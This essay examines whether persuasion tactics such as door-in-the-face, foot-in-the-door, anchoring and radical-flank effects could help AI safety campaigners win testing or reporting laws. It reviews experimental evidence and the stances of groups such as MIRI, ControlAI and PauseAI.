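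In the 50-year review, the technique was better at getting people to agree when few would have accepted the smaller request on its own, as in a hostile Senate. But it also worked better on students, so it may work less well on senators. The averages may also hide people who react the wrong way. According to UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013), the technique can backfire with people who think less concretely.

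Lobbying has a similar gap between agreeing and doing. A senator who has just rejected a ban may tell a lobbyist that testing "sounds reasonable", which is easy to say and commits him to very little. Months later he has to vote, after hearing from the companies and his party's leaders. The figure for doing is a better guide to that vote than the figure for agreeing, although no experiment in these reviews shows that carrying out a request in a study is equivalent to voting on a bill.

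### Whether lawmaking meets the conditions

The technique seems to depend on conditions that were easy to create in the zoo experiments. Some of these conditions exist in Congress, but rarely all at once.

The best-supported condition is that the same person makes both requests. The 1975 experiment with two assistants supports it, and Feeley and colleagues found that changing the requester made a significant difference across the literature. In Congress, the superintelligence ban and the FRONTIER Act have different sponsors, so a senator who has turned down Sanders has received no concession from Trahan. Sanders could propose a testing mandate himself, if his colleagues believed he would settle for one.

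How the listener regards the requester may also matter. In an experiment in the virtual world There.com, a stranger's avatar asked other users to take screenshots at 50 places and then, after a refusal, at one. The technique worked less well when the avatar had dark skin, but skin colour made no difference when the stranger started with the small request. If prejudice can weaken the effect, hostility between political parties might too, though the experiment did not test this.

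Delay is a second difficulty. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an early meta-analysis, found that door-in-the-face worked only when the delay between requests was brief. In a restaurant experiment, waitresses offered dessert and, if the customer refused, offered tea or coffee either at once or three minutes later. Customers ordered more hot drinks only when the second offer came at once. Feeley and colleagues found a reliable effect when there was no delay, but could not show that delay made a significant difference, so the evidence is less uniform than the restaurant experiment suggests. Still, bills take months, and any feeling of obligation would have to last through many other meetings.

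AI safety looks like a cause that should suit the technique. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the topic has to benefit society for the technique to work, although the cheese seller's success and Feeley's weaker results on this point make that doubtful as a strict rule. But legislators disagree about which AI policies would benefit society, whereas no student in Arizona thought that a trip to the zoo would harm the youngsters. A senator may believe that mandatory testing would slow American companies and help China, and so consider it responsible not to support it.

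Someone then has to refuse the larger request, but most members of Congress have never had to, because the ban bills are still in committee. Those who do refuse may be glad to. Leicht expects moderates to condemn the data centre moratorium for political gain, in which case they are unlikely to feel guilty. A private meeting is more promising because the senator has to disappoint someone in person and has no audience to impress.

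Finally, the opening request has to be large without seeming absurd. The analysis of concession sizes supports a large opening request, but it also found that people's ratings of a request's size were distinct from their ratings of its legitimacy. Two years of weekly volunteering is an enormous favour, but a normal one for a detention centre to request. Legislators who take extinction risk seriously may likewise see a ban on superintelligence as a lot to ask, but for an understandable reason. Others will find the request ridiculous, and dropping it won't look to them like much of a concession. Making the opening request smaller is also risky, because in at least one experiment a small retreat produced less agreement than asking for the smaller favour alone.

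The closest match in Congress is probably a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill. A member could propose a two-year pause, lose the vote, and propose mandatory testing a few minutes later to the same colleagues, who had just refused on the record. A lobbyist can do something similar in an official's office. *Pharmaceutical engagement and policy development*, a guide to influencing drug policy, describes opening with a large demand and then scaling it down as one tactic for such meetings. A national campaign that keeps demanding a ban is different because it doesn't address particular people or follow their refusal with an immediate, smaller request.

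### Starting with the smaller request

The foot-in-the-door technique reverses the order, starting with a small request and following it with a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned American housewives and asked whether several men could come to their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of the women who had received no earlier call agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap several days before. Familiarity alone didn't explain the difference. About 28% agreed if an earlier call had only told them about the organisation, and about 33% if they had consented to an interview that the caller then postponed.

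In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put a large road safety billboard in their front yards. Fewer than 17% agreed when they had received no earlier request, but 76% agreed if, two weeks before, they had accepted a request to display a small sign about safe driving. An earlier small favour for a different cause, or of a different kind, raised agreement to about 48%. A different person made the second request and acted as though he had no connection to the first requester. The groups had only 19 to 25 people each, so these rates are rough, but they show that the technique can work after a delay and with a different requester.

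The usual explanation is *self-perception*. People who agree to a small favour without pressure conclude that they are the sort of person who supports such things, and act accordingly when asked for more. Payment should prevent this, since it gives them another reason for having agreed. In one test, 45% of people agreed to a long telephone interview when callers made no smaller request first. The figure was 64% among people who had already given a short interview for nothing, and 33% among those paid $1.50 for one. Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Donald Gorassini and James Olson found that the people who came to see themselves as more helpful after a small favour were not the ones who went on to grant the larger one.

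On average, the two techniques are about equally effective. Dillard and colleagues found an effect of r = 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and r = 0.15 for door-in-the-face, which by the conversion above would raise a 30% chance of agreement to about 44% and 43%. A later comparison of 22 studies found no significant difference between them. The techniques differ much more in the conditions under which they work. Dillard and colleagues found that delay did not affect foot-in-the-door, and other reviews found that it works even when different people make the two requests. A legislature, where months pass and bills change sponsors, is closer to those conditions than to a conversation on a campus path.

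This is a reason to ask for compute reporting before testing, but it doesn't guarantee that testing will follow. People who refuse the first small favour nearly always refuse the larger one too, so the sequence doesn't help with a senator who opposes even reporting. The payment result also makes the method harder to apply to Congress, where members trade votes. A senator who supports a reporting rule in return for a research laboratory in his state can attribute his vote to the laboratory, and has no reason to start thinking of himself as a supporter of AI safety. It also isn't obvious why one vote should change how he sees himself when he casts hundreds of others. The homeowners went from a small sign to a large one, which is comparable to going from reporting to testing. Going from reporting to a ban on superintelligence is a much larger step.

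Dariusz Dolinski tested when to make a second request by asking people for two equally demanding favours, such as completing a questionnaire and recording a passage from a book. People who had refused the first favour were more likely to grant the second if he asked immediately, while those who had granted the first were more likely to grant the second if he waited two or three days. This suggests that an advocate should bring up testing before the meeting ends if a senator has just rejected a pause, but should let some time pass before asking for more if the senator has just agreed to support reporting.

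## Whether people who demand a ban can give ground

A senator who has just refused to support a ban will see a request for a testing mandate as a concession only if she believes the campaigners are giving something up. She also has to gain something from the deal, perhaps an end to their campaign against her. Campaigners who say that anything short of a ban risks human extinction will struggle to meet both conditions. She may conclude that they never believed their own warning if they call testing a fair settlement, but she gains very little if they accept testing and keep demanding a ban.

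People who demand a ban can consistently say that testing is useful but insufficient. Similarly, a doctor can be glad that a patient has cut down from forty cigarettes a day to thirty, but she wouldn't promise to stop mentioning cigarettes in return. In a negotiation over testing, the other side would want a promise of that kind, to stop demanding a ban.

### How ban advocates describe smaller measures

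Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that it wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" will stop future AI systems from destroying humanity. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would leave safety laws "ground down into ineffective compromises". Even a pause can fall short of this standard, as in the *TIME* essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", which MIRI lists as background reading.

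As part of the strategy, MIRI also makes what it calls "a less dramatic request" for governments and AI companies to prepare an *off switch*, meaning the rules and controls that would let them halt dangerous AI development later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of four possible futures also favours preparing the off switch first and perhaps halting later. A government can't stop training runs it doesn't know about, so compute reporting would help build the off switch. MIRI could support a reporting law for that reason without taking back anything it has said about extinction.

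MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an example of the treaty MIRI has in mind. The current draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and prohibits those above 10²⁴, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Monitoring would start at a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and the prohibition at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Governments would use the monitoring to enforce the ban.

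ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, also asks for some modest measures. Alongside the ban, its plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, lists a licensing system and a duty to show, before anyone runs a model, that it won't use forbidden capabilities. It presents these as national steps towards a treaty. The group is much less favourable to such measures as substitutes for a ban. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour warn of pressure to take "half-measures" and of "weak, unfocused policies" that would not prevent superintelligence. They also avoid campaigning on other AI risks, because they think a vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful.

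Elmore, of PauseAI US, is more relaxed about partial gains, which she regards as a bonus. But none of these groups regards a testing mandate as enough, and companies already suspect that small laws will lead to larger ones. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (September 2025), Albergotti wrote that AI companies opposed a California reporting bill, SB 53, as the first step down a slippery slope, although it was milder than one the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Anthropic, however, supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Still, a company that fears larger laws will follow has little reason to make concessions on a reporting law that ban advocates describe as groundwork.

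### What a campaign group can offer

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted a British bill to prevent the development of superintelligence but needed a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, to introduce it. A group without a vote can give ground by endorsing someone else's bill, keeping quiet about that bill's weaknesses or ending its own campaign.

An endorsement is most valuable when it comes from a group that is hard to please. If MIRI called a testing bill adequate, a senator could show the statement to worried voters. But MIRI earned its reputation for strictness by saying such bills are inadequate, and it would lose some of that reputation by endorsing one. It could honestly call the bill "better than nothing", but that would be less useful to the senator.

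A group's offer to stop campaigning is worth more to politicians the more pressure the group can put on them. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and the post estimates that these emails alone persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign the group's campaign statement, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature. Ending the emails would therefore reduce the pressure on MPs only a little, and ControlAI couldn't stop PauseAI from sending its own.

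The largest offer a campaigner can make is to end her campaign, and a simple calculation shows why the other side might not believe she would do it. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% with no new rules, 45% with a testing mandate and 5% with a ban. Companies offer to let the testing mandate pass if she gives up her campaign, after which a ban has no chance. The table uses two estimates of the campaign's chance of success from Miotti and colleagues, who give ControlAI about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million.

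| What the campaigner does | Risk if the campaign has a 10% chance | Risk if it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the deal and keeps campaigning | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Accepts testing and stops | 45% | 45% |
| Accepts testing, then starts campaigning again | 41% | 33% |

If she has a 10% chance of winning, taking the deal is slightly better for her than refusing it, but at 30% it is much worse. So leaders have the least reason to end the campaigns that companies most want to stop. In both columns she does best by taking the deal and breaking her promise, which gives the companies a reason not to trust her promise. The risk figures are invented, but the last row stays the best as long as testing reduces the risk, a ban reduces it further and the testing law doesn't make a ban less likely. She might keep her word to protect her reputation for future deals, but people who think humanity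 may not survive the decade have less reason to care about those.

Legislators can make more credible trades. A senator can withdraw an amendment in return for a change to the bill, and everyone can see how she votes afterwards. Companies can trade too. The committee analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and blocked local regulation of frontier models. Three trade groups registered as "oppose-unless-amended", which gives the bill's author a reason to ask what changes would end their opposition. A list of amendments and supporters doesn't prove that the amendments won the support, but it shows the sort of terms companies can ask for.

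Three advocacy organisations, including Encode Justice, sponsored SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it, so these organisations could agree to weaken a clause in exchange for support. ControlAI can likewise offer to change clauses in its own bill, but that offer is worth less because private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

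### The honesty objection

Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, and a co-author named Gabe wrote a post that attacked taking public positions for tactical reasons, on moral grounds. They had met many people in AI safety who privately wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, but publicly advocated only what they thought feasible. Leahy and Gabe call it lying to hide a belief when doing so predictably misleads others, whatever the intention. They think this also isolates anyone who does call for a stop, because politicians then hear that most experts disagree.

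Leahy and Gabe's main example is the *responsible scaling policy*, a company's voluntary commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They object that the Alignment Research Center, a research group, presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. This is the contrast argument, since the moratorium makes a voluntary policy look moderate. They consider the comparison harmful because AI companies then used it against them.

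One reader replied that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless she conceals her preference for $20. Another reader, who works in animal advocacy, thought the post would rule out compromise and doubted that other social movements would have made progress without it. A third pointed out that many people who don't call for a stop may not want one, and worried that others would accuse them of being secretly dishonest.

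The wage example is a good defence of people who ask for less than they want, but this tactic often involves asking for more. Someone who thinks $15 is the right wage and demands $20 to get it has misrepresented her view, and so has a campaigner who demands an AI ban when she would oppose one. By Leahy and Gabe's own standard, inflating a position is as dishonest as softening it. But a campaigner who believes both that a ban would be best and that testing would help can emphasise either belief without misleading anyone, provided she answers truthfully when a senator asks about the other.

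Some campaigners would be happy with a ban but think it has almost no chance. They can honestly tell a senator this, but the senator will then know they don't expect to get one.

Tactical speech is also hard to plan, according to *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, because nobody can reliably predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react to a statement or to one another's reactions. The post's advice is usually to say what you believe. Its main AI example is of understatement by people in effective altruism, who spent years softening their warnings about extinction before advances in AI changed the debate anyway. The post leaves open whether the same advice holds for legislative negotiation, where professionals get quick feedback. This matters here because a private offer to one senator is much easier to plan than a shift in public opinion.

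### When the other side knows it is a tactic

Advocates discuss the tactic openly online, so a senator's staff can easily find it. Knowing about anchoring seems to give little protection when people estimate simple numbers. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported that a warning helped people move further from a starting figure they had thought of themselves, such as nine months when estimating the length of an elephant's pregnancy. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues ran three replications with 653 participants in total, described in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022), and found no evidence that forewarning changed the effect, whether the figure came from the participant or the experimenter. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another replication, from 2021, that found evidence against the original claim about self-generated figures.

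These results come from people who were making estimates, not negotiating with an opponent. A senator who discovers that a ban demand is a bluff learns that the campaigners would accept less, which is more useful to her than knowing that numbers can bias her. In the factory sale, buyers bid more when they thought the seller was powerful, and a seller who admits to bluffing looks less powerful.

Warnings may also matter more when the demand comes with arguments. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe a common assumption among psychologists that people resist a persuasive message more if they know it is coming. Partly for this reason, experimenters usually don't tell participants to expect an appeal. Health campaigns use warnings to prepare teenagers for pressure to take drugs. If the assumption is right, exposing the tactic could make the arguments for a ban less persuasive,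 even if a compute threshold remained just as appealing.

*I was going to offer $10,000 but…* (Bhatia and Gunia, 2018) comes closest to testing a demand that everyone knows has been withdrawn. It studied *phantom anchors*, aggressive figures that a negotiator mentions and immediately retracts, as when a seller says he was going to ask for $10,000 but can offer $8,000. Negotiators who did this received less aggressive counteroffers and got better deals, both when they bargained over a fixed sum and when the two sides could gain by trading across issues. They also seemed more manipulative. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that 50 salespeople said they used the method about a third of the time.

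A retracted figure can still work, but it harms the relationship. That matters more for a safety group, which has to go back to the same congressional offices for years, than for a car seller who may never meet the buyer again. Bhatia and Gunia found that the retreat seemed less manipulative when the situation made it look like a real concession. An objective justification, such as a published price guide for a used car, also helped. AI campaigners have no similarly accepted justification for a ban, because experts disagree about the risk it would prevent. The studies concern figures, so they are better evidence for saying "we were going to ask for a year of outside testing, but four months would do" than for saying "we were going to ask for a ban".

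People may be judged more harshly for dropping a moral demand than a practical one. Tamar Kreps and colleagues asked people about politicians who changed their minds on same-sex marriage or the death penalty after taking either a moral or a pragmatic stand. In Kreps's summary, quoted by the University of Utah, leaders with a moral stance look inspiring at first but "end up looking worse if they change their minds". A demand to prevent human extinction is a strongly moral one. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, Fritz (2023) objects that these studies leave out details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. He thinks leaders can use such details to show they are sincere.

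A campaigner could follow that advice if she had learned something new, for example that a testing method works much better than she expected. It is harder to follow if only the offer has changed. She could then say that she still wants a ban but will accept testing for now. She wouldn't appear to have reversed her position, but she would be conceding little. Miotti and colleagues say politicians find it "weak and almost fake" when somebody signs one statement about extinction and then goes quiet. A group that went quiet after winning a testing law might make the same impression.

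### Wanting a pause and offering to negotiate

Some campaigners say openly that they want a pause but are willing to negotiate. This is honest, and it lets legislators know that the campaigners would welcome smaller measures. Critics within AI safety reply that this approach loses political influence, because opponents can quote the demand for a pause and leave out the offer to negotiate. Opponents have less to quote against a group that has only ever asked for reporting and transparency. Offering to negotiate also weakens the campaigners' opening position, because legislators know before they offer anything that the campaigners will accept less.

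Adding "but we will negotiate" to a demand for a ban offers little protection, because opponents can quote the demand without the offer, whether the speaker was sincere or bluffing. According to *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, activists in 2020 hoped the slogan "Defund the Police" would make smaller police reforms look centrist, but Republicans tied it to Democrats everywhere, and moderates spent two years distancing themselves from a position most of them had never held. This is one case, and nobody knows how the reforms would have fared without the slogan.

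Keeping quiet about a pause only partly protects a group from suspicion, since some companies treated even California's reporting bill as a slippery slope. The risk of speaking openly also depends on the group. MIRI already accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, so adding that it will negotiate would do little further harm to its standing with opponents. A think tank known for supporting modest transparency rules would risk much more by announcing that it wants a pause.

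Sincere advocates can more easily negotiate the terms of a ban than accept a testing mandate in its place. Sanders and Casar would outlaw any system that meets either of their two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition might soon cover commercial products. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his proposal, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI. Dropping the first definition would be a real concession to companies, and a sponsor who mainly fears extinction could make it without contradicting himself.

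People can also support an off switch while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever use it. In March 2026, a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts the amendment among the results of ControlAI's campaign, though the Commons had not yet considered it when the post appeared. ControlAI can support such a power as a step towards a ban, and an MP who opposes a ban can vote for it as a precaution, without either having to believe that the other has conceded anything.

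## When one group demands a ban and another asks for less

A campaign that demands a ban has trouble settling for a testing mandate, but it doesn't have to settle if another group asks for the mandate. PauseAI can keep calling for a halt while a think tank that never wanted one proposes testing, and neither has to bluff or retreat. This tactic needs at least two groups, unlike door-in-the-face, where the same requester makes both requests. The ban campaign serves as the movement's radical flank, and the think tank hopes to look reasonable by comparison.

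In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Haines defines these effects as the ways radical groups help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. Outsiders decide whether a group counts as radical, based on its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. His best-known case is the American civil rights movement. As the research group Social Change Lab summarises it, white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations such as the NAACP in the 1960s because more radical ones existed. History alone can't settle whether radical groups cause moderate ones to succeed, since a moderate group that is already winning money and attention may drive a rival to radical tactics.

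Some AI campaigners take a different model from animal advocacy. The Humane League asks food companies to promise better treatment of animals. Companies may agree more readily because activists such as Direct Action Everywhere might otherwise break into their farms and film what they find. A company in this position is trying to avoid something worse, whatever it thinks of the Humane League. The AI equivalent would be a developer that accepts testing because it fears a ban will pass. This works only if the ban is a serious threat. Studies of public attitudes can't test this model because they measure whether people think better of moderates when a radical group is also campaigning.

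### Why the same demand could help or hurt

A voter who hears one group demand a ban and another propose testing might support the second group more because it seems moderate by contrast, or less because his dislike of the ban spreads to it (assimilation). Much depends on whether he can tell the two groups apart, so moderates have a reason to stress their differences and opponents of regulation have a reason to blur them. Social Change Lab suspects that a radical flank helps most in large movements, such as the climate movement, where people can easily distinguish the factions. AI safety is a smaller and newer cause, and many voters could not name any group that works on it.

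### Separating aims from tactics

Radical groups often have both extreme aims and extreme tactics, so it is hard to tell which affects the moderate groups in their movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the two in online experiments with 2,772 participants across two studies. Each participant read about two organisations in the same movement. The first had either moderate or radical aims, and either peaceful or radical tactics. The second was a moderate organisation, described the same way to everyone.

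In the climate experiment, 1,656 participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In one version, the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years. In the other, it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then read about Global Warming Warning, a group that lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

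The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The moderate group demonstrated against the inhumane treatment of animals raised for food. The other group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its activists either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails and sometimes advocated violence.

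| The neighbouring group | Support for the moderate group, animal study (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate group, climate study (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates. Averaged over both kinds of aim, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate study and from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal study, or about 0.14 standard deviations in each. Willingness to attend Global Warming Warning's events or sign its petitions also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1.

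The reason seems to be contrast. When Climate Action Today was violent, participants rated Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical (14.9 instead of 19.1), although they had read the same description of them. They also felt closer to Global Warming Warning's members, and Simpson and colleagues think this closeness produced the extra support. But the researchers measured these attitudes without varying them, so some participants may have felt close to the group because they already supported it. The researchers also found slight evidence of assimilation: after they accounted for how popular participants believed the moderates to be, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

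Radical aims had much less effect. In the climate study, average support for the moderates was 71.0 when the other group had moderate aims and 71.5 when it had radical ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 71% of the time (P = 0.71). The other group's aims had no significant effect on any other outcome for the moderates either. In the animal study, radical aims raised identification with the moderates from about 4.1 to 4.4 but barely changed support for them. The climate study did not reproduce the gain in identification.

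Radical aims sharply reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal study, support for the group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end meat-eating altogether. Radical tactics had a smaller effect, lowering support from 3.94 to 2.99. Radical aims and radical tactics each reduced support for Climate Action Today as well.

### A ban is a radical aim

A ban on superintelligence is a radical aim, but the organisations that demand it mostly pursue it peacefully, by lobbying, sending emails, drafting bills and holding legal demonstrations. They belong in the table's row for radical aims and peaceful tactics. The argument for demanding a ban therefore relies on radical aims, which did not reliably raise support for the moderates and greatly reduced support for the group that adopted them.

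Demanding a ban may be worth the loss of popularity for campaigners who sincerely want one. A group that demands a ban only as a tactic would be giving up its own popularity for a benefit to others that nobody has demonstrated.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because the public treats actions, such as smashing a window, as better evidence than words, such as a bold mission statement. If they are right, a ban demand might affect opinion more once it is introduced as a bill, since introducing a bill is an action. But it is also an ordinary part of politics, unlike the stone and bottle throwing in the experiment.

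The experiments don't rule out that radical aims help moderates. In both studies, support for the moderates was slightly higher beside a peaceful group with radical aims than beside a peaceful group with moderate ones, by 1.8 points out of 100 for climate and 0.22 points out of 7 for animals. Neither difference is statistically significant if the experimental groups were about equal in size. On the same assumption, the climate results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. Even the larger gap between support for the moderates beside a violent group with moderate aims (73.5) and beside a peaceful one with radical aims (70.2) is one that chance would produce about 9% of the time.

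The two treatments also differed in strength. Participants rated Climate Action Today's aims 26 points more radical in the radical-aims version, and its tactics 46 points more radical in the radical-tactics version. If the benefit to moderates grows in proportion to how radical the other group looks, radical aims should have added about two points, and the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. A campaigner could reasonably say that demanding a ban might help a little, but couldn't cite this research as evidence that it does.

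Simpson and colleagues also measured support for a moderate organisation, whereas a campaigner wants support for a law. People can come to like an organisation without changing their minds about the law it proposes. The team asked about broader goals mainly to check whether radical tactics reduced support for them. In the animal study, the other group's radical tactics made no difference to how likely people were to eat less meat or to their answers on related issues. In the climate study, the tactics did not lower support for climate policies, but the team reported no gain either.

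### Conditions that favoured contrast

Simpson and colleagues point out that their procedure may have encouraged participants to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes, which made the difference easy to see. With a longer gap, they might have remembered only a vague impression of the movement and judged the moderates by it. A voter who hears about the Sanders-Casar bill in September and a testing bill in March has that longer gap.

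Nobody in the experiments tried to link the two groups. In politics, an industry lobbyist can say that a testing mandate is the first stage of a ban, and a lawmaker may connect the two unprompted. Simpson and colleagues expect efforts to link the groups to weaken the benefit and, in extreme cases, to turn it into harm. On the other hand, the moderates in the experiments never criticised the radicals, and doing so might have strengthened the contrast.

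The participants were also ordinary members of the public, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers studied public opinion because it can affect laws later, and they did not test how legislators react. The effect of the radical flank did not depend on participants' party, which is encouraging for a movement that needs Republican votes. However, Republican participants supported the moderate groups less to begin with.

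### Violent neighbours in Britain and America

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments before they knew of Simpson's results. They varied only the groups' tactics. In the British experiment, 485 participants read a made-up article about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. In two of the three versions, a group called PlanetVeg demonstrated peacefully. In one of these, a second group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful. In the other, SuperGreens harassed people who ignored its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Average support for PlanetVeg on a seven-point scale was 3.36 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent (d = 0.50), a much larger gain than in Simpson's studies.

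The reason for the gain is less clear. Participants supported PlanetVeg more when it appeared beside the violent SuperGreens, even though they also rated it slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08). Contrast between the groups should have made it look less extreme. Participants may have felt closer to PlanetVeg because it was the better of the two groups, even while SuperGreens' reputation made them see it as somewhat more extreme.

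The American experiment, with 455 participants, concerned a county where two groups wanted a ban on fracking. The moderates demanded the ban too, and differed from the radicals only in not rioting or destroying property. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant (d = 0.16). Dasch and colleagues found a gain among participants who already cared about the environment and none among those who didn't, though the difference between these two sets of participants was not significant. If that pattern is real, it counts against the tactic, because a testing bill needs to win over people who don't yet care about AI risk. The radicals had less support when they appeared beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

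The article in the American version also said that the two groups had split from a single organisation over tactics. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this shared history may be one reason the moderates gained less. AI safety groups often have similar histories, with overlapping staff, funders and arguments.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a later self-published study, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found that support for PlanetVeg was almost the same whether SuperGreens was peaceful or violent (d = 0.03). With so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. That casts doubt on the original 0.50 but is consistent with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's participants were also less conservative than the British ones.

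Whether moderates benefit from a more radical group may depend on what they say about it. The preprint *They’re going too far* describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and region. A radical group increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. Participants saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more.

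That result makes it harder for the two groups to divide the roles as friendly partners. Brendan Steinhauser gave the superintelligence bill's sponsors credit but asked for something more measured, which falls between distancing and endorsement. A think tank that applied the Austrian result would say outright that a ban goes too far. This would hurt the ban campaign, and it would be dishonest if the think tank's staff privately wanted a ban. But the Austrian moderates distanced themselves from radical actions such as vandalism, and it isn't clear that criticising a peaceful group's goal would have the same effect.

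### The motorway blockade

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil protesters climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey the public just before and just after the protest. The survey asked about Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate environmental organisation, and 1,415 people answered both times. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the research in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

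The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the surveys tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This link was statistically significant (P = 0.007) but weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with an extra 0.09 points of support, and awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. Even if the whole link is causal, it accounts for about a third of the average rise in support (0.02 of 0.06 points).

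The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth may not be causal. Nobody could randomly assign people to hear about the blockade, and those who followed the news closely that fortnight would have seen more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change generally. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time. Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain everything, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was not also linked to support for climate policies. It concedes that asking about the two organisations one after the other may have sharpened the contrast between them.

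The result on policies matters more for the argument about AI laws. Support for climate policies rose between the surveys, probably because of the summit, but the rise was not linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil (the estimate was slightly negative and not significant, P = 0.19). A radical flank can therefore increase support for a moderate organisation without increasing support for its policies. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with greater awareness linked to lower policy support among people who had never felt close to Friends of the Earth.

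The designers of the *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* chose policy items that matched the demands of both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, including an end to new oil and gas licences and a government programme of home insulation. So the two organisations wanted similar things and differed mainly in their tactics. By contrast, an AI ban campaign behaves much like a think tank that favours testing, but has different demands.

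### The cost of radical tactics

Disruptive protests bring moderates only a small gain and may harm the cause itself, even if this evidence seems to favour them over bolder demands for an AI ban. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report six experiments in which extreme protest actions, such as blocking highways and vandalising property, lowered support for the movements that used them. In five of the six, they also lowered support for the movement's central cause. Jarren Nylund and colleagues, whose work appears in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), also found that disruptive protests alienated people from the activists, but they found no evidence that the protests reduced support for climate action.

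Violence is wrong, and it is also even less likely to help. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups can either strengthen or weaken moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. In some experiments, however, moderates gained when presented alongside people who threw stones. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in experiments read short, even-handed descriptions, while real coverage is often slanted, as Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter*. For example, according to the Hamburg researchers, German newspapers covered the road-blocking group Last Generation mainly as a matter of extremism and crime.

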